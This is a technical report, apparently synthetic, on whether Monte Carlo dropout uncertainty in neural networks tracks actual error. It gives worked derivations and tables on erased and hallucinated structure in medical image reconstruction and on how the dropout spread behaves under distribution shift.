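# Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Model Error: Erased Structure, Invented Structure and Misplaced Confidence

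## Dropout uncertainty, erased structure and invented structure

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. It runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of internal units each time, and uses the disagreement between the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. Ideally, the disagreement is large where the prediction is wrong.

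Medical imaging shows why such a warning would be useful. To shorten an MRI examination, a scanner can collect a fraction of the usual measurements and leave a neural network to reconstruct the full picture. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes a competition in this task on brain scans. One entry, working from a quarter of the measurements, produced a blood vessel that the patient did not have, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. *PatchDenoiser* (2026) describes the opposite problem in low-dose CT, where networks that remove noise can smooth some patches so heavily that small vessels become harder to see. A radiologist would want a warning in both cases, because there is no true picture to compare with. The usual quality scores do not help much either, since images with invented structure in the competition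 still scored high on structural similarity, which measures how closely a reconstruction matches the full scan.

### How MC dropout works

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. Dropout began as a training technique to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples. For each training example, dropout randomly keeps each unit outside the last layer with probability *p* and otherwise sets its value to zero. (Some works use *p* for the probability of dropping a unit instead.) After training, practitioners usually switch dropout off and multiply the weights by *p* to compensate for keeping every unit. The same input then always gives the same output.

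MC dropout leaves the random draws on. For a new input *x* the steps are:

1. Draw a fresh mask, that is, a fresh random choice of the units to set to zero.
2. Run the network with that mask and store the output *f*ₜ(*x*).
3. Repeat until there are *T* outputs.
4. Take their mean as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad s^2(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)^2-\mu(x)^2$$

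The square root *s*(*x*) is the standard deviation across the runs; either quantity can serve as the dropout spread. When the output is an image, the formulas apply to each pixel separately and give an uncertainty map alongside the predicted image. *Compensating for visibility artefacts in photoacoustic imaging with a deep learning approach* (2020) used 20 runs to produce such a map for photoacoustic imaging, which forms images from sound waves that light sets off in the object. In the single image illustrated, the map of the spread resembled the map of the actual error, as users would hope, and was high at a small vessel that the network had not fully recovered.

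The number of runs needed, *T*, depends on the purpose. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots and found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the spread. The amount of computation grows with *T*, although the runs can be done in parallel.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) established the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, where they argued that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. This is a probabilistic model that keeps a distribution over possible functions instead of settling on one. On this interpretation, which later work disputes, each mask is a sample from an approximate posterior distribution over the network's weights, and the spread of the resulting predictions measures model uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani claimed that the estimate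 requires no change to the network and does not reduce accuracy, so it works on networks already trained with dropout. On regression benchmarks, they reported better predictive likelihood and lower error than earlier approximate Bayesian methods.

Their variance formula also includes a constant for observation noise. This adds the same amount to every prediction's variance, so it does not change which predictions look more uncertain than others. Only the spread of predictions across dropout samples can help pick out errors.

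### Uncertainty over classes

A classifier gives a probability for each class, and the runs of MC dropout give *T* such sets of probabilities. Write *p*ₜ(*c*) for the probability of class *c* in run *t*, and *p̄*(*c*) for its average over the runs. Two quantities then summarise the result, in the form that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) sets out:

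$$H=-\sum_c \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c), \qquad I=H-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_c p_t(c)\log p_t(c)\Big)$$

The first, *H*, is the predictive entropy. It is near zero when the averaged probabilities strongly favor one class. With two classes and natural logarithms, its maximum is 0.693, reached when both classes are equally probable. The second, *I*, is the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single runs. It measures the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between runs.

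Suppose a network labels each pixel of a scan as "vessel" or "background", and that four runs give the following results at three pixels.

| Pixel | Probability of vessel in the four runs | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single runs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Contested | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
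| Settled | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the undecided and contested pixels, since both average to 0.50. Mutual information distinguishes them because the runs disagree only at the contested pixel. The settled pixel is more worrying. If a real vessel passes through it, the network has missed the vessel even though all three uncertainty measures are as low there as anywhere in the table. This can happen because the measures are calculated only from the outputs of the runs, not from the ground truth.

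In an example from Gal's thesis, the runs do disagree when they should. He rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in twelve steps and passed each version through a digit-recognition network 100 times. The network's answer changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images it classified as 5, the probabilities from different runs were spread across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a user could see that the label was unreliable.

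### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers usually interpret these quantities as measures of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a scan too coarse to separate a thin vessel from its surroundings, and a better model cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. A network trained on few patients with surgical staples has epistemic uncertainty about such patients. The standard method treats the average entropy of the single runs as aleatoric and the mutual information as epistemic, so the undecided pixel above would reflect ambiguous data and the contested pixel would reflect missing knowledge.

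Variance splits the same way. For a class with averaged probability *p̄*, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) divides the total variance, *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), into the average of *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) and the variance of *p*ₜ across models. At the contested pixel, this gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, where 0.2025 is the squared dropout spread.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. The two scores also move together in practice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. *Structural Limits of the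 Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty falls although the training information is still inadequate. Low mutual information therefore does not establish that the model has learned the answer. A score's usefulness as a warning has to be judged by comparing it with the model's actual errors.

### Erasure and hallucination

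An erasure is an error in which the output lacks real structure. A hallucination is an error in which the output contains structure, or states a fact, that is not real. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows an example of each from earlier work. A brain reconstruction contains an extra sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface), and a knee reconstruction is missing the evidence of a torn meniscus.

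Writers on medical imaging define "hallucination" differently. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, use it for both invented and erased structure, which they call additive and subtractive hallucinations. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)*, recommend using it only for invented structure and class an omitted lesion as a general error. The narrower definition is better for studying dropout, because there is no reason to assume that the runs disagree equally in the two cases. If every run leaves a vessel out, the runs agree on an empty background. Some errors both erase and invent structure. Several entries in the MRI competition, for example, turned an abnormality into what looked like a normal groove or vessel.

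Both errors arise in image reconstruction because more than one image fits sparse measurements, as *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains, and the method has to fill the gap with prior assumptions about what images look like. A neural network learns those assumptions from its training data. In an experiment in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers pasted a realistic detail from one MRI image into another, choosing a detail that barely changed the undersampled measurements, and reconstructed the image with and without it. The two reconstructions were nearly the same, so the detail would be lost if the patient really had it.

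Erasure can also be partial. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) inserted small artificial lesions into low-dose CT images and calculated how easy they were to detect before and after a network removed the noise. For the lesions with the highest contrast, detectability fell in all 27 runs. A full-dose scan would have raised it by only about 2%, so denoising could have improved detection only slightly. The loss varied with the contrast of the lesion, so a single average figure for image quality would not reveal it.

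The same two words apply to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel to outline organs or lesions. A tumour that the network leaves unmarked is an erasure, and an outline around healthy tissue is a hallucination. Only "hallucination" applies easily to text, because a written answer has no fixed set of structures it should contain. In text, it means a false statement of fact or, in a second sense that Xia and colleagues record, a departure from the instructions or source document. They also note that some false claims, called "confabulations", change arbitrarily with irrelevant factors such as the random seed, while others are systematic and may come from flawed training data. Disagreement between repeated runs could plausibly expose confabulations, but it is hard to see how it would expose an error that every run repeats.

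### Measuring whether uncertainty follows error

Error tracking means that uncertainty is higher where error is larger. When the error is a quantity, such as the difference in brightness between a predicted pixel and the true one, the simplest measure is the correlation between uncertainty and error. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation (or, for a rank correlation, no consistent ordering). A negative value, called a sign reversal, means that uncertainty is lower where error is larger. This is worse than a score unrelated to error, because a user who sends the most uncertain predictions for review will pick out the better ones.

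When each prediction is either right or wrong, the usual measure of how well uncertainty separates the two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means wrong predictions tend to have lower uncertainty than right ones.

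Selective prediction puts the score to work. The user keeps the predictions with the lowest uncertainty and hands the rest to a person or a fallback. The share kept is the coverage, and the error rate among the kept predictions is the risk. Take five scans, in order of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Prediction | Coverage down to this row | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.10 | wrong | 40% | 50% |
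| 0.20 | right | 60% | 33% |
| 0.30 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A wrong prediction can be paired with a right one in six ways, and the wrong one has the higher uncertainty in four of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. The average of the last column, roughly 30%, approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. If the two errors were at the bottom of the table, it would be 13%. Even with an AUROC of 0.67, a hospital that accepted the two least uncertain predictions would get one of them wrong. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, call a wrong prediction with a high confidence score a "silent failure".

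AURC depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the score ranks them. In the chest X-ray tests of Bungert and colleagues, the AURC of one MC dropout score, the averaged probability of the predicted class, rose from 14.9% on familiar data to 22.1% on images from a different source. AURC alone cannot distinguish whether more errors, a worse ranking or both caused the rise. Calibration is a separate property. A classifier that gives every answer a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are all the same and so cannot separate correct answers from errors.

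Results also depend on whether uncertainty is compared with error per pixel, per object or per case. A correlation over pixels gives most of its weight to large regions, so a missed vessel a few pixels wide hardly affects it. A per-object measure tests whether uncertainty was high at a missed lesion, but a system that scores only the objects it finds has no score for one it missed. A per-case measure tests whether the scans with the highest overall uncertainty have the most errors. A hospital needs to know this to choose scans for review, but it does not show where in a scan the errors are.

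Researchers also blur images by increasing amounts and check whether average uncertainty rises with average error. These averages can be perfectly correlated even if, at every level of blur, wrong answers tend to have lower uncertainty scores than correct ones. The score would then mislead a doctor about an individual patient.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, give examples such as new weather or camera set-ups for a self-driving car and different imaging protocols in biomedicine; other names for it include "domain shift", "dataset shift" and "covariate shift". For medical images, Bungert and colleagues distinguish between image corruption, new scanners or clinical sites, and disease variants absent from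 the training data.

Models tend to do worse under distribution shift, so researchers often test an uncertainty score by checking whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This is a different task from ranking the model's own errors, because a model can be wrong on a familiar scan and right on an unfamiliar one.

In the MRI competition, all the training data came from Siemens scanners, and one track tested the networks on scans from GE and Philips machines. The GE files lacked part of the raw data that the Siemens files contained, and many networks reconstructed them poorly. Most networks reconstructed the Philips scans more faithfully, probably because Philips stores its raw data as Siemens does. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the GE and Philips scans equally, while a score that tracked error would generally be higher for the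 GE scans.

The opposite mismatch occurs in the skin-lesion images of Bungert and colleagues. Some malignant lesions from a new clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. In the network's internal representation they fell among the benign lesions, so the network misclassified them with high confidence even though the data had shifted.

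## Why the spread of dropout predictions can shrink as structure disappears

The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, and dropout spread measures only the variance. If every run leaves out the same vessel, the mistake is part of the bias and the spread does not reflect it. Under some conditions the spread even falls as more of the vessel disappears, because it depends on the size of the network's output and not on what is missing from it.

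### Errors that every run repeats

Let the measured value at an input *x* be *y* = *g*(*x*) + *ε*, where *g*(*x*) is the true value and *ε* is random noise with mean zero and variance *σ*². Over all possible masks, the runs of MC dropout have mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *s*²(*x*). The expected squared error of a single run is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t(x)-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\mu(x)-g(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{s^2(x)}_{\text{variance}}$$

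The three parts add up with no cross terms because the noise is independent of the masks and the runs' deviations from their mean average to zero. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2024) extends this kind of split from squared error to proper scores, which are loss functions that a forecaster minimises by predicting the true probabilities. The argument therefore also applies to classifiers and image generators.

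Practitioners usually report the mean of the runs. Averaging *T* runs reduces the last term to *s*²/*T* and leaves the other two unchanged, so with 100 runs the variance adds almost nothing to the error of the reported prediction. The spread can still be a useful warning if inputs with a large spread also tend to have a large bias, but the formula does not require this.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured dropout variance and bias on data from a known curve, using a network with a drop rate of 0.2. With 100 training examples, the average variance was 0.009, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.095, and the average bias was 0.190, twice that standard deviation. With 500 examples, the bias fell to 0.119 but the variance barely changed, at 0.008. Across the eight uncertainty methods they tested, bias was often larger than the estimated epistemic uncertainty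 and largely uncorrelated with it. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

Their figure for bias is an average over networks trained on different samples of data. A hospital has one trained network, and every dropout mask also repeats any errors from that network's particular training data and random starting weights. To see how much these errors add, Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks on 20 data sets. With 100 examples in each set, the networks' predictions had a variance of 0.041, more than four times the dropout estimate.

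Some of the error that the dropout spread misses can appear as noise instead. Many regression networks have a second output that estimates the noise variance at each input. Training fits this output to the remaining squared errors, so its expected value is the true noise variance *σ*² plus the squared error of the predicted mean. If a network already smooths out a structure in its training data, a score that includes the learned noise may therefore be high there. The learned noise does not capture the error from structure that disappears only under distribution shift, because that error was absent during training.

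*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues with an impossibility theorem, which states that the spread of an "epistemically calibrated" model's predictions cannot encode bias. Epistemic calibration requires, among other things, that the model's mean prediction be calibrated. The paper still defends such models, arguing that their uncertainty can be trusted locally wherever this condition holds. That defence does not cover a network that erases structure under distribution shift, because the network's mean prediction is wrong.

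Extra runs do not help either, since they only make the estimates of *μ* and *s* more precise. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) describes a network that classified fewer than 1% of actions correctly on body-pose data from real gyms, whether it used 5, 10, 20 or 30 dropout runs. In each case, the risk stayed at 100% at every level of coverage. This flat risk curve is weak evidence against dropout as a way of ranking errors, because no ranking can lower the risk much when nearly every answer is wrong. The accuracy figures do show that averaging more runs did not correct the mistake the runs shared.

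Measuring the bias requires the true values. *Spatio-Temporal Forecasting of Retaining Wall Deformation* (2026) had them from simulations and field measurements, and used dropout runs to split the forecast errors into bias and variance. The single models had consistent, systematic bias. A model that combined several of them had a bias close to zero but higher variance in the first forecast steps. At those steps, an engineer who compared the models by dropout variance alone would have preferred the more biased ones.

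### How the spread depends on the output

The simplest case to calculate is a network with dropout just before a linear output layer. The drop rate *p* is the probability that dropout sets a unit to zero. As in most current software, dropout also divides the units it keeps by 1 − *p*, so that the average output over masks equals the output with dropout off.

Unit *i* has the value *h*ᵢ and the output layer gives it the weight *w*ᵢ, so it contributes *c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ to the output. In any one run this becomes *c*ᵢ/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p* and zero with probability *p*. Its mean is *c*ᵢ, its mean square is *c*ᵢ²/(1 − *p*), and its variance is the mean square minus *c*ᵢ², which comes to *c*ᵢ²*p*/(1 − *p*). Dropout draws the units independently, so the variances add:

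$$\mu=\sum_i c_i,\qquad s^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

*Global SNR Estimation of Speech Signals Using Entropy and Uncertainty Estimates* (Aralikatti, Margam and colleagues, 2018) derives the same sum of squares for a layer without the rescaling. Omitting the rescaling changes only the factor in front of the sum. The formula does not contain the true value *g*; the spread depends on the drop rate and the sizes of the contributions, which are the same whether the output is right or wrong.

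Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out that in a trained single-layer network with equal weights, the variance of the predictions is proportional to the square of the value the network learns to output. It doesn't depend on the number of training examples or how noisy they are. They checked this with 500 units and a target of 10. At a drop rate of 0.2, the predicted variance was 0.050 and the measured variance was 0.058. When they made the training data ten times noisier, the variance rose only to 0.076, which they attribute to sampling noise. At a drop rate of 0.5, the predicted variance was 0.199 and the measured values were 0.214 and 0.249. The spread thus depended mainly on the drop rate, which users choose and therefore have to tune.

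Larger networks behaved similarly. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small non-linear network on noise-free curves, with no constant term in the last layer. Its uncertainty band was wide where the curve was high and narrow where the curve was near zero. The data were equally good everywhere, so the band's width did not reflect how well the network could learn each part of the curve.

### Erased and invented structure in the formula

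The rest of the argument is this report's own derivation from the variance formula, not a published result, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions.

Suppose four units each contribute 0.25 to the predicted brightness of a vessel, and *p* = 0.5, so the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1. The output is 1, the variance is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.5. Now suppose the scan comes from an unfamiliar machine and each contribution falls to 0.05. The output falls to 0.2 and the spread to 0.1. If the true brightness is 1, the error has risen from 0 to 0.8 while the spread has fallen to a fifth of what it was. None of the sixteen possible masks gives an output above 0.4, so no run can reach the true value.

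If the true brightness is 0, the original output of 1 is a hallucination. Its spread of 0.5 is well above that of an empty background, so it would stand out on an uncertainty map. But if the same output came from 100 contributions of 0.01, the variance would be 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 and the spread only 0.1.

| Case | Contributions | Output | True value | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure shown correctly | four of 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
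| Structure erased because contributions shrink | four of 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Structure erased because contributions cancel | four of 0.25 and four of −0.20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination from a few units | four of 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hallucination from many units | one hundred of 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

When the same four units produce a vessel, the spread is the same whether the vessel is real or invented. A radiologist who checked every bright spot with high spread would catch the invented vessel, but would also have to check the real ones. Two of the serious errors have the lowest spread in the table.

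The hallucination from many units is probably the more typical kind in a large network. Training with dropout minimises the squared error averaged over masks, which includes *s*² by the decomposition above. For a given output, the sum of *c*ᵢ² is smallest when many units make small, equal contributions, so training favours that arrangement for any structure the network produces often. If the network then produces the same structure where there is none, the spread will be small. Penalising *s*² can also make a small network's outputs too low. Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for the trained weights implies that, for a target of 1, a network with four units and a drop rate of 0.5 would learn an average output of 0.8. With 500 units, the shortfall is only 0.2%.

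The spread can rise when positive and negative contributions cancel. In the third row of the table, the original contributions are intact, but the shift has added negative ones that almost offset them. The error is again 0.8, but the spread rises to 0.64 because the formula squares each contribution before adding. Whether erasure lowers the spread therefore depends on how the structure was lost.

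### When the correlation changes sign

Suppose a structure of strength *m* comes from *K* equal contributions and distribution shift removes a fraction *a* of each. The output is (1 − *a*)*m*, and

$$\text{error}=a\,m,\qquad \text{spread}=k(1-a)\,m,\qquad k=\sqrt{\frac{p}{K(1-p)}}$$

As *a* rises, the error grows and the spread shrinks. At *a* = 1 the structure is gone, and both the output and the spread are zero, as they would be over empty background. The uncertainty map in the photoacoustic study described earlier likewise could not flag structures that were missing altogether. But if *a* is fixed and *m* increases, error and spread both rise in proportion to *m*.

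The same network can therefore show a positive correlation in one analysis and a negative one in another. With *k* = 0.5, three structures of different strengths give the following values under two levels of shift:

| Strength of structure | Error, mild shift (*a* = 0.2) | Spread, mild shift | Error, severe shift (*a* = 0.8) | Spread, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
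| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Within each level of shift, the correlation between spread and error is exactly 1. From one level to the other, the average error quadruples while the average spread falls to a quarter. Pooling all six cases gives a correlation of −0.43. An evaluation on scans from one machine could therefore find that spread tracks error almost perfectly, yet the spread could still fall when a hospital moves to a machine on which the network does much worse.

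Empty background further inflates the correlation over pixels, because a background pixel that the network leaves empty has almost no error and almost no spread. If all the vessels in an image have strength 1 and lose 80% of their brightness, each vessel pixel has an error of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1. With zero for both at each background pixel, the correlation over pixels is again 1. This shows that the network is less certain about vessels than about empty space, which was also true before the vessels faded.

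When strength and damage both vary, their relative variation decides the sign. If they vary independently, the covariance between the logarithms of error and spread is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log m)+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log a,\ \log(1-a)\big)$$

The second term is negative because 1 − *a* falls as *a* rises. The correlation will be positive if the structures in a test set differ greatly in strength but are damaged fairly uniformly, and negative if they are similar in strength but damaged very unequally. Hallucinations raise the correlation because their error is the output, and the spread is proportional to the output when the number of equal contributions is fixed. Averaging over all errors can hide opposite behaviour in erasures and hallucinations.

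### Whether contributions really shrink

The derivation assumes that distribution shift makes contributions smaller. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found support for this in image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For squared error this is the average training label, and for classification it is the frequency of each class. When they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, the signals in the later layers became weaker, so the output depended mostly on the constants that the network adds at each layer.

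A classifier that behaves this way can still show high uncertainty. With ten equally common classes, the constant answer is 10% for each, which is the most uncertain prediction possible, so predictive entropy rises even if the runs agree. In segmentation, the constant answer may be much less uncertain. If 1% of the training pixels are vessel, the best constant answer is a 1% probability of vessel, whose predictive entropy is only 0.056. A network that fell back on this answer would predict background everywhere with high confidence.

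Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. The internal signals grew on inputs that they had altered to fool a digit classifier. The signals also grew when a network that estimated people's ages processed photographs with added impulse noise (scattered pixels set to extreme values), possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In cases like these, the variance formula would predict a rise in spread. Kang and colleagues did not measure dropout spread, so their results support one step of the argument but not its conclusion.

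Their explanation also complicates that step, because the spread may depend a good deal on where dropout is applied in the network. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the directions to which the next layer's weights respond. When features and weights are poorly aligned, positive and negative contributions cancel, but this does not reduce the sum of their squares, so dropout at that layer could still produce a large spread. In later layers the features themselves are small, so dropout there would produce little spread.

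Three further features of real networks can change the result.

The output layer usually adds a constant, called a bias term (unrelated to statistical bias), which dropout does not change. The spread is then proportional to the output's distance from that constant. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 everywhere. Training brought the last weights to zero and the bias term to 0.5, so the spread vanished. The output was correct in this case, but a network whose output falls back to its constants on an unfamiliar input could lose its spread in the same way while being wrong.

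Layer normalisation rescales the features of each input to a standard size. If it is applied after the features shrink and before dropout, it can undo a uniform reduction, but it cannot restore a structure whose features have shrunk relative to the rest. Batch normalisation usually uses fixed averages from training at prediction time, so it does not correct for a weak input. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends with either kind of normalisation and with none.

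**Dropout in earlier layers.** Units then vary between runs before the last mask acts on them. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) gives the rule for passing a mean and a variance through a dropout layer. With the rescaling used here, and if the contributions are independent, a contribution with mean *c*ᵢ and existing variance *v*ᵢ adds

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,c_i^2+\frac{v_i}{1-p}$$

to the variance of the output. The second part can be large even if the average contribution is small. If each of the four faded contributions of 0.05 already varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the final spread would be 0.57 instead of 0.1.

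Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, tested the position of dropout directly. The networks estimated how much a treatment would change the outcome for an individual. A shared encoder turned the person's characteristics into internal features, and two output heads predicted the outcome with and without treatment. Doyle switched dropout on in the encoder alone, in the heads alone, and in both, and compared the variance with the actual error on synthetic data:

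| Dropout active in | Rank correlation with error, strong shift | Moderate shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Output heads | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

For the head that predicted the outcome with treatment, the correlation reversed sign under strong shift, to −0.33. This fits the idea that spread from the last layers is least reliable when inputs are unfamiliar. Verdoja and Kyrki had suggested using dropout only in the inner layers for a related reason, since non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link between the size of the output and the spread. However, the encoder and the heads differed much less on real data about twins with an artificial shift, where the correlation was 0.89 for the encoder and 0.85 for the heads. Doyle's experiments also did not separate erased structure from other errors, so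 they cannot show that shrinking contributions caused the reversal.

### Saturation

Classifiers and segmentation networks add another step. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a pixel belongs to a vessel, the last layer produces a number *z*, called a logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability *q* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). This function is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and its slope is *q*(1 − *q*). If the logits vary only a little between runs, then

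$$\operatorname{Var}(q)\approx [q(1-q)]^2\,\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

At *q* = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.0625, and at *q* = 0.01 it is about 0.0001. The same variance in the logits therefore produces about 640 times less variance in the probabilities at *q* = 0.01, or a standard deviation about 25 times smaller. If the logits have a standard deviation of 0.4, the probabilities have one of 0.1 around *q* = 0.5 but only 0.004 around *q* = 0.01. A missed vessel with a predicted probability of 1% would show little spread even if its logits varied as much as those of a pixel near 50%. The same happens at 99%, so confident hallucinations can also show little spread.

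Sigmoid saturation and smaller contributions together shrink the spread of the predictions. Suppose a bias term of −4.6 makes "background" the default answer, with a vessel probability of 1%. At a faint vessel, 100 units contribute 0.046 each, which brings the logit to 0 and the probability to 50%. With a drop rate of 0.5, the logit has a spread of 0.46 and the probability a spread of about 0.115. If distribution shift cuts every contribution to a fifth, the logit falls to −3.68, the probability to 2.5% and the spread of the probability to about 0.002. This is a roughly fiftyfold drop in spread, with a factor of five due to the smaller contributions and a factor of about ten due to saturation. Predictive entropy gives no better warning, since it also falls, from 0.69 to about 0.12.

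The approximation fails when the logits vary widely. If the mean logit corresponds to a probability of 1% and the standard deviation is 3, a run one standard deviation above the mean would give 17%, and some runs would clearly predict "vessel". Saturation therefore mainly hides moderate disagreement between runs.

Aralikatti and colleagues ran into this problem when using dropout spread in a speech-recognition network to estimate how noisy a recording was. They got better results by measuring the spread before the softmax, the equivalent of the sigmoid for more than two classes. Inside the network, units whose output rises in proportion to any positive input worked better than sigmoid or tanh units. The researchers attribute this to saturation, because a unit on the flat part of its curve passes on little of the variance from earlier layers.

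Their main result also shows that spread does not always fall under distribution shift. They trained the network on clean speech and tested it with sixteen kinds of background noise, and the dropout spread rose as the noise grew louder. In kitchen noise at −10 decibels, where the noise carries ten times the power of the speech, a formula based on the spread estimated the noise level with an average error of 2.6 decibels, compared with 8.7 for a formula based on the entropy of the network's output. Based on the variance formula, the spread may rise because background noise adds energy to a recording and so increases the contributions, whereas a faded vessel removes signal. They did not test this explanation. They measured how well spread predicts the noise level, which is different from predicting which words the network gets wrong.

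### Errors shared by separately trained networks

Training several networks separately, as in a deep ensemble, captures some variation that dropout masks cannot. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) pooled the runs of dropout networks with different random starting weights and found a wider spread in regions without training data. The networks had learned different curves there, a difference that was not visible from applying different masks to any one network.

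But separate networks can also make the same mistake. In Doyle's synthetic tests, the disagreement among five networks correlated with error at 0.83 under strong shift but only 0.04 under moderate and mild shift, where dropout did better. Doyle attributes the weak correlation to the five networks having converged on nearly the same solution.

*A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) gives a clear example of erasure with low variance. Gruber and Buettner trained 20 image generators, each on its own sample of 60,000 handwritten digits, and compared the generated images with real ones. They measured variance across the 20 generators rather than with dropout. When all digits were common in the training data, variance and error had a correlation of about 0.95 across the digits.

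They then cut the digit 0 to about 1% of each training set. After five rounds of training, the generators began to show mode collapse on zeros, meaning that they stopped reproducing this rare group. The bias for zeros rose, but the variance kept falling. Each generator had seen different images, but all of them had seen too few zeros, so they failed in the same way. This is a more demanding test than the one MC dropout provides, because dropout varies the masks of a single network but not its training data. However, the result concerns whole collections of generated images and does not show how variance would behave for a missing detail in one scan.

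Gruber and Buettner also found a sign reversal in speech synthesis. They measured how much a single model's outputs varied for each sentence. After training, this variation had a strong negative correlation with error, so the outputs tended to vary least for the sentences the model had learned worst.

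## Whether dropout uncertainty grows away from the training data

The variance formula for a final dropout layer depends on the drop rate and the sizes of the units' contributions, but not directly on how many training examples were near the input. The training data can still affect the spread through the weights. If dropout approximates Bayesian inference well, the spread should be larger where data are scarce and shrink as data accumulate. Researchers have checked both predictions, mostly on small problems where they could compare dropout with a nearly exact Bayesian answer.

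### What Bayesian inference predicts

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a distribution over the weights that seem plausible before training. The training data *D* turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights *θ* that fit the data well:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The prediction is an average over the posterior, and the epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among networks drawn from it. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so researchers often use variational inference, which approximates it with the closest distribution from a simpler family. With dropout, each distribution in that family is one set of learned weights combined with random masks.

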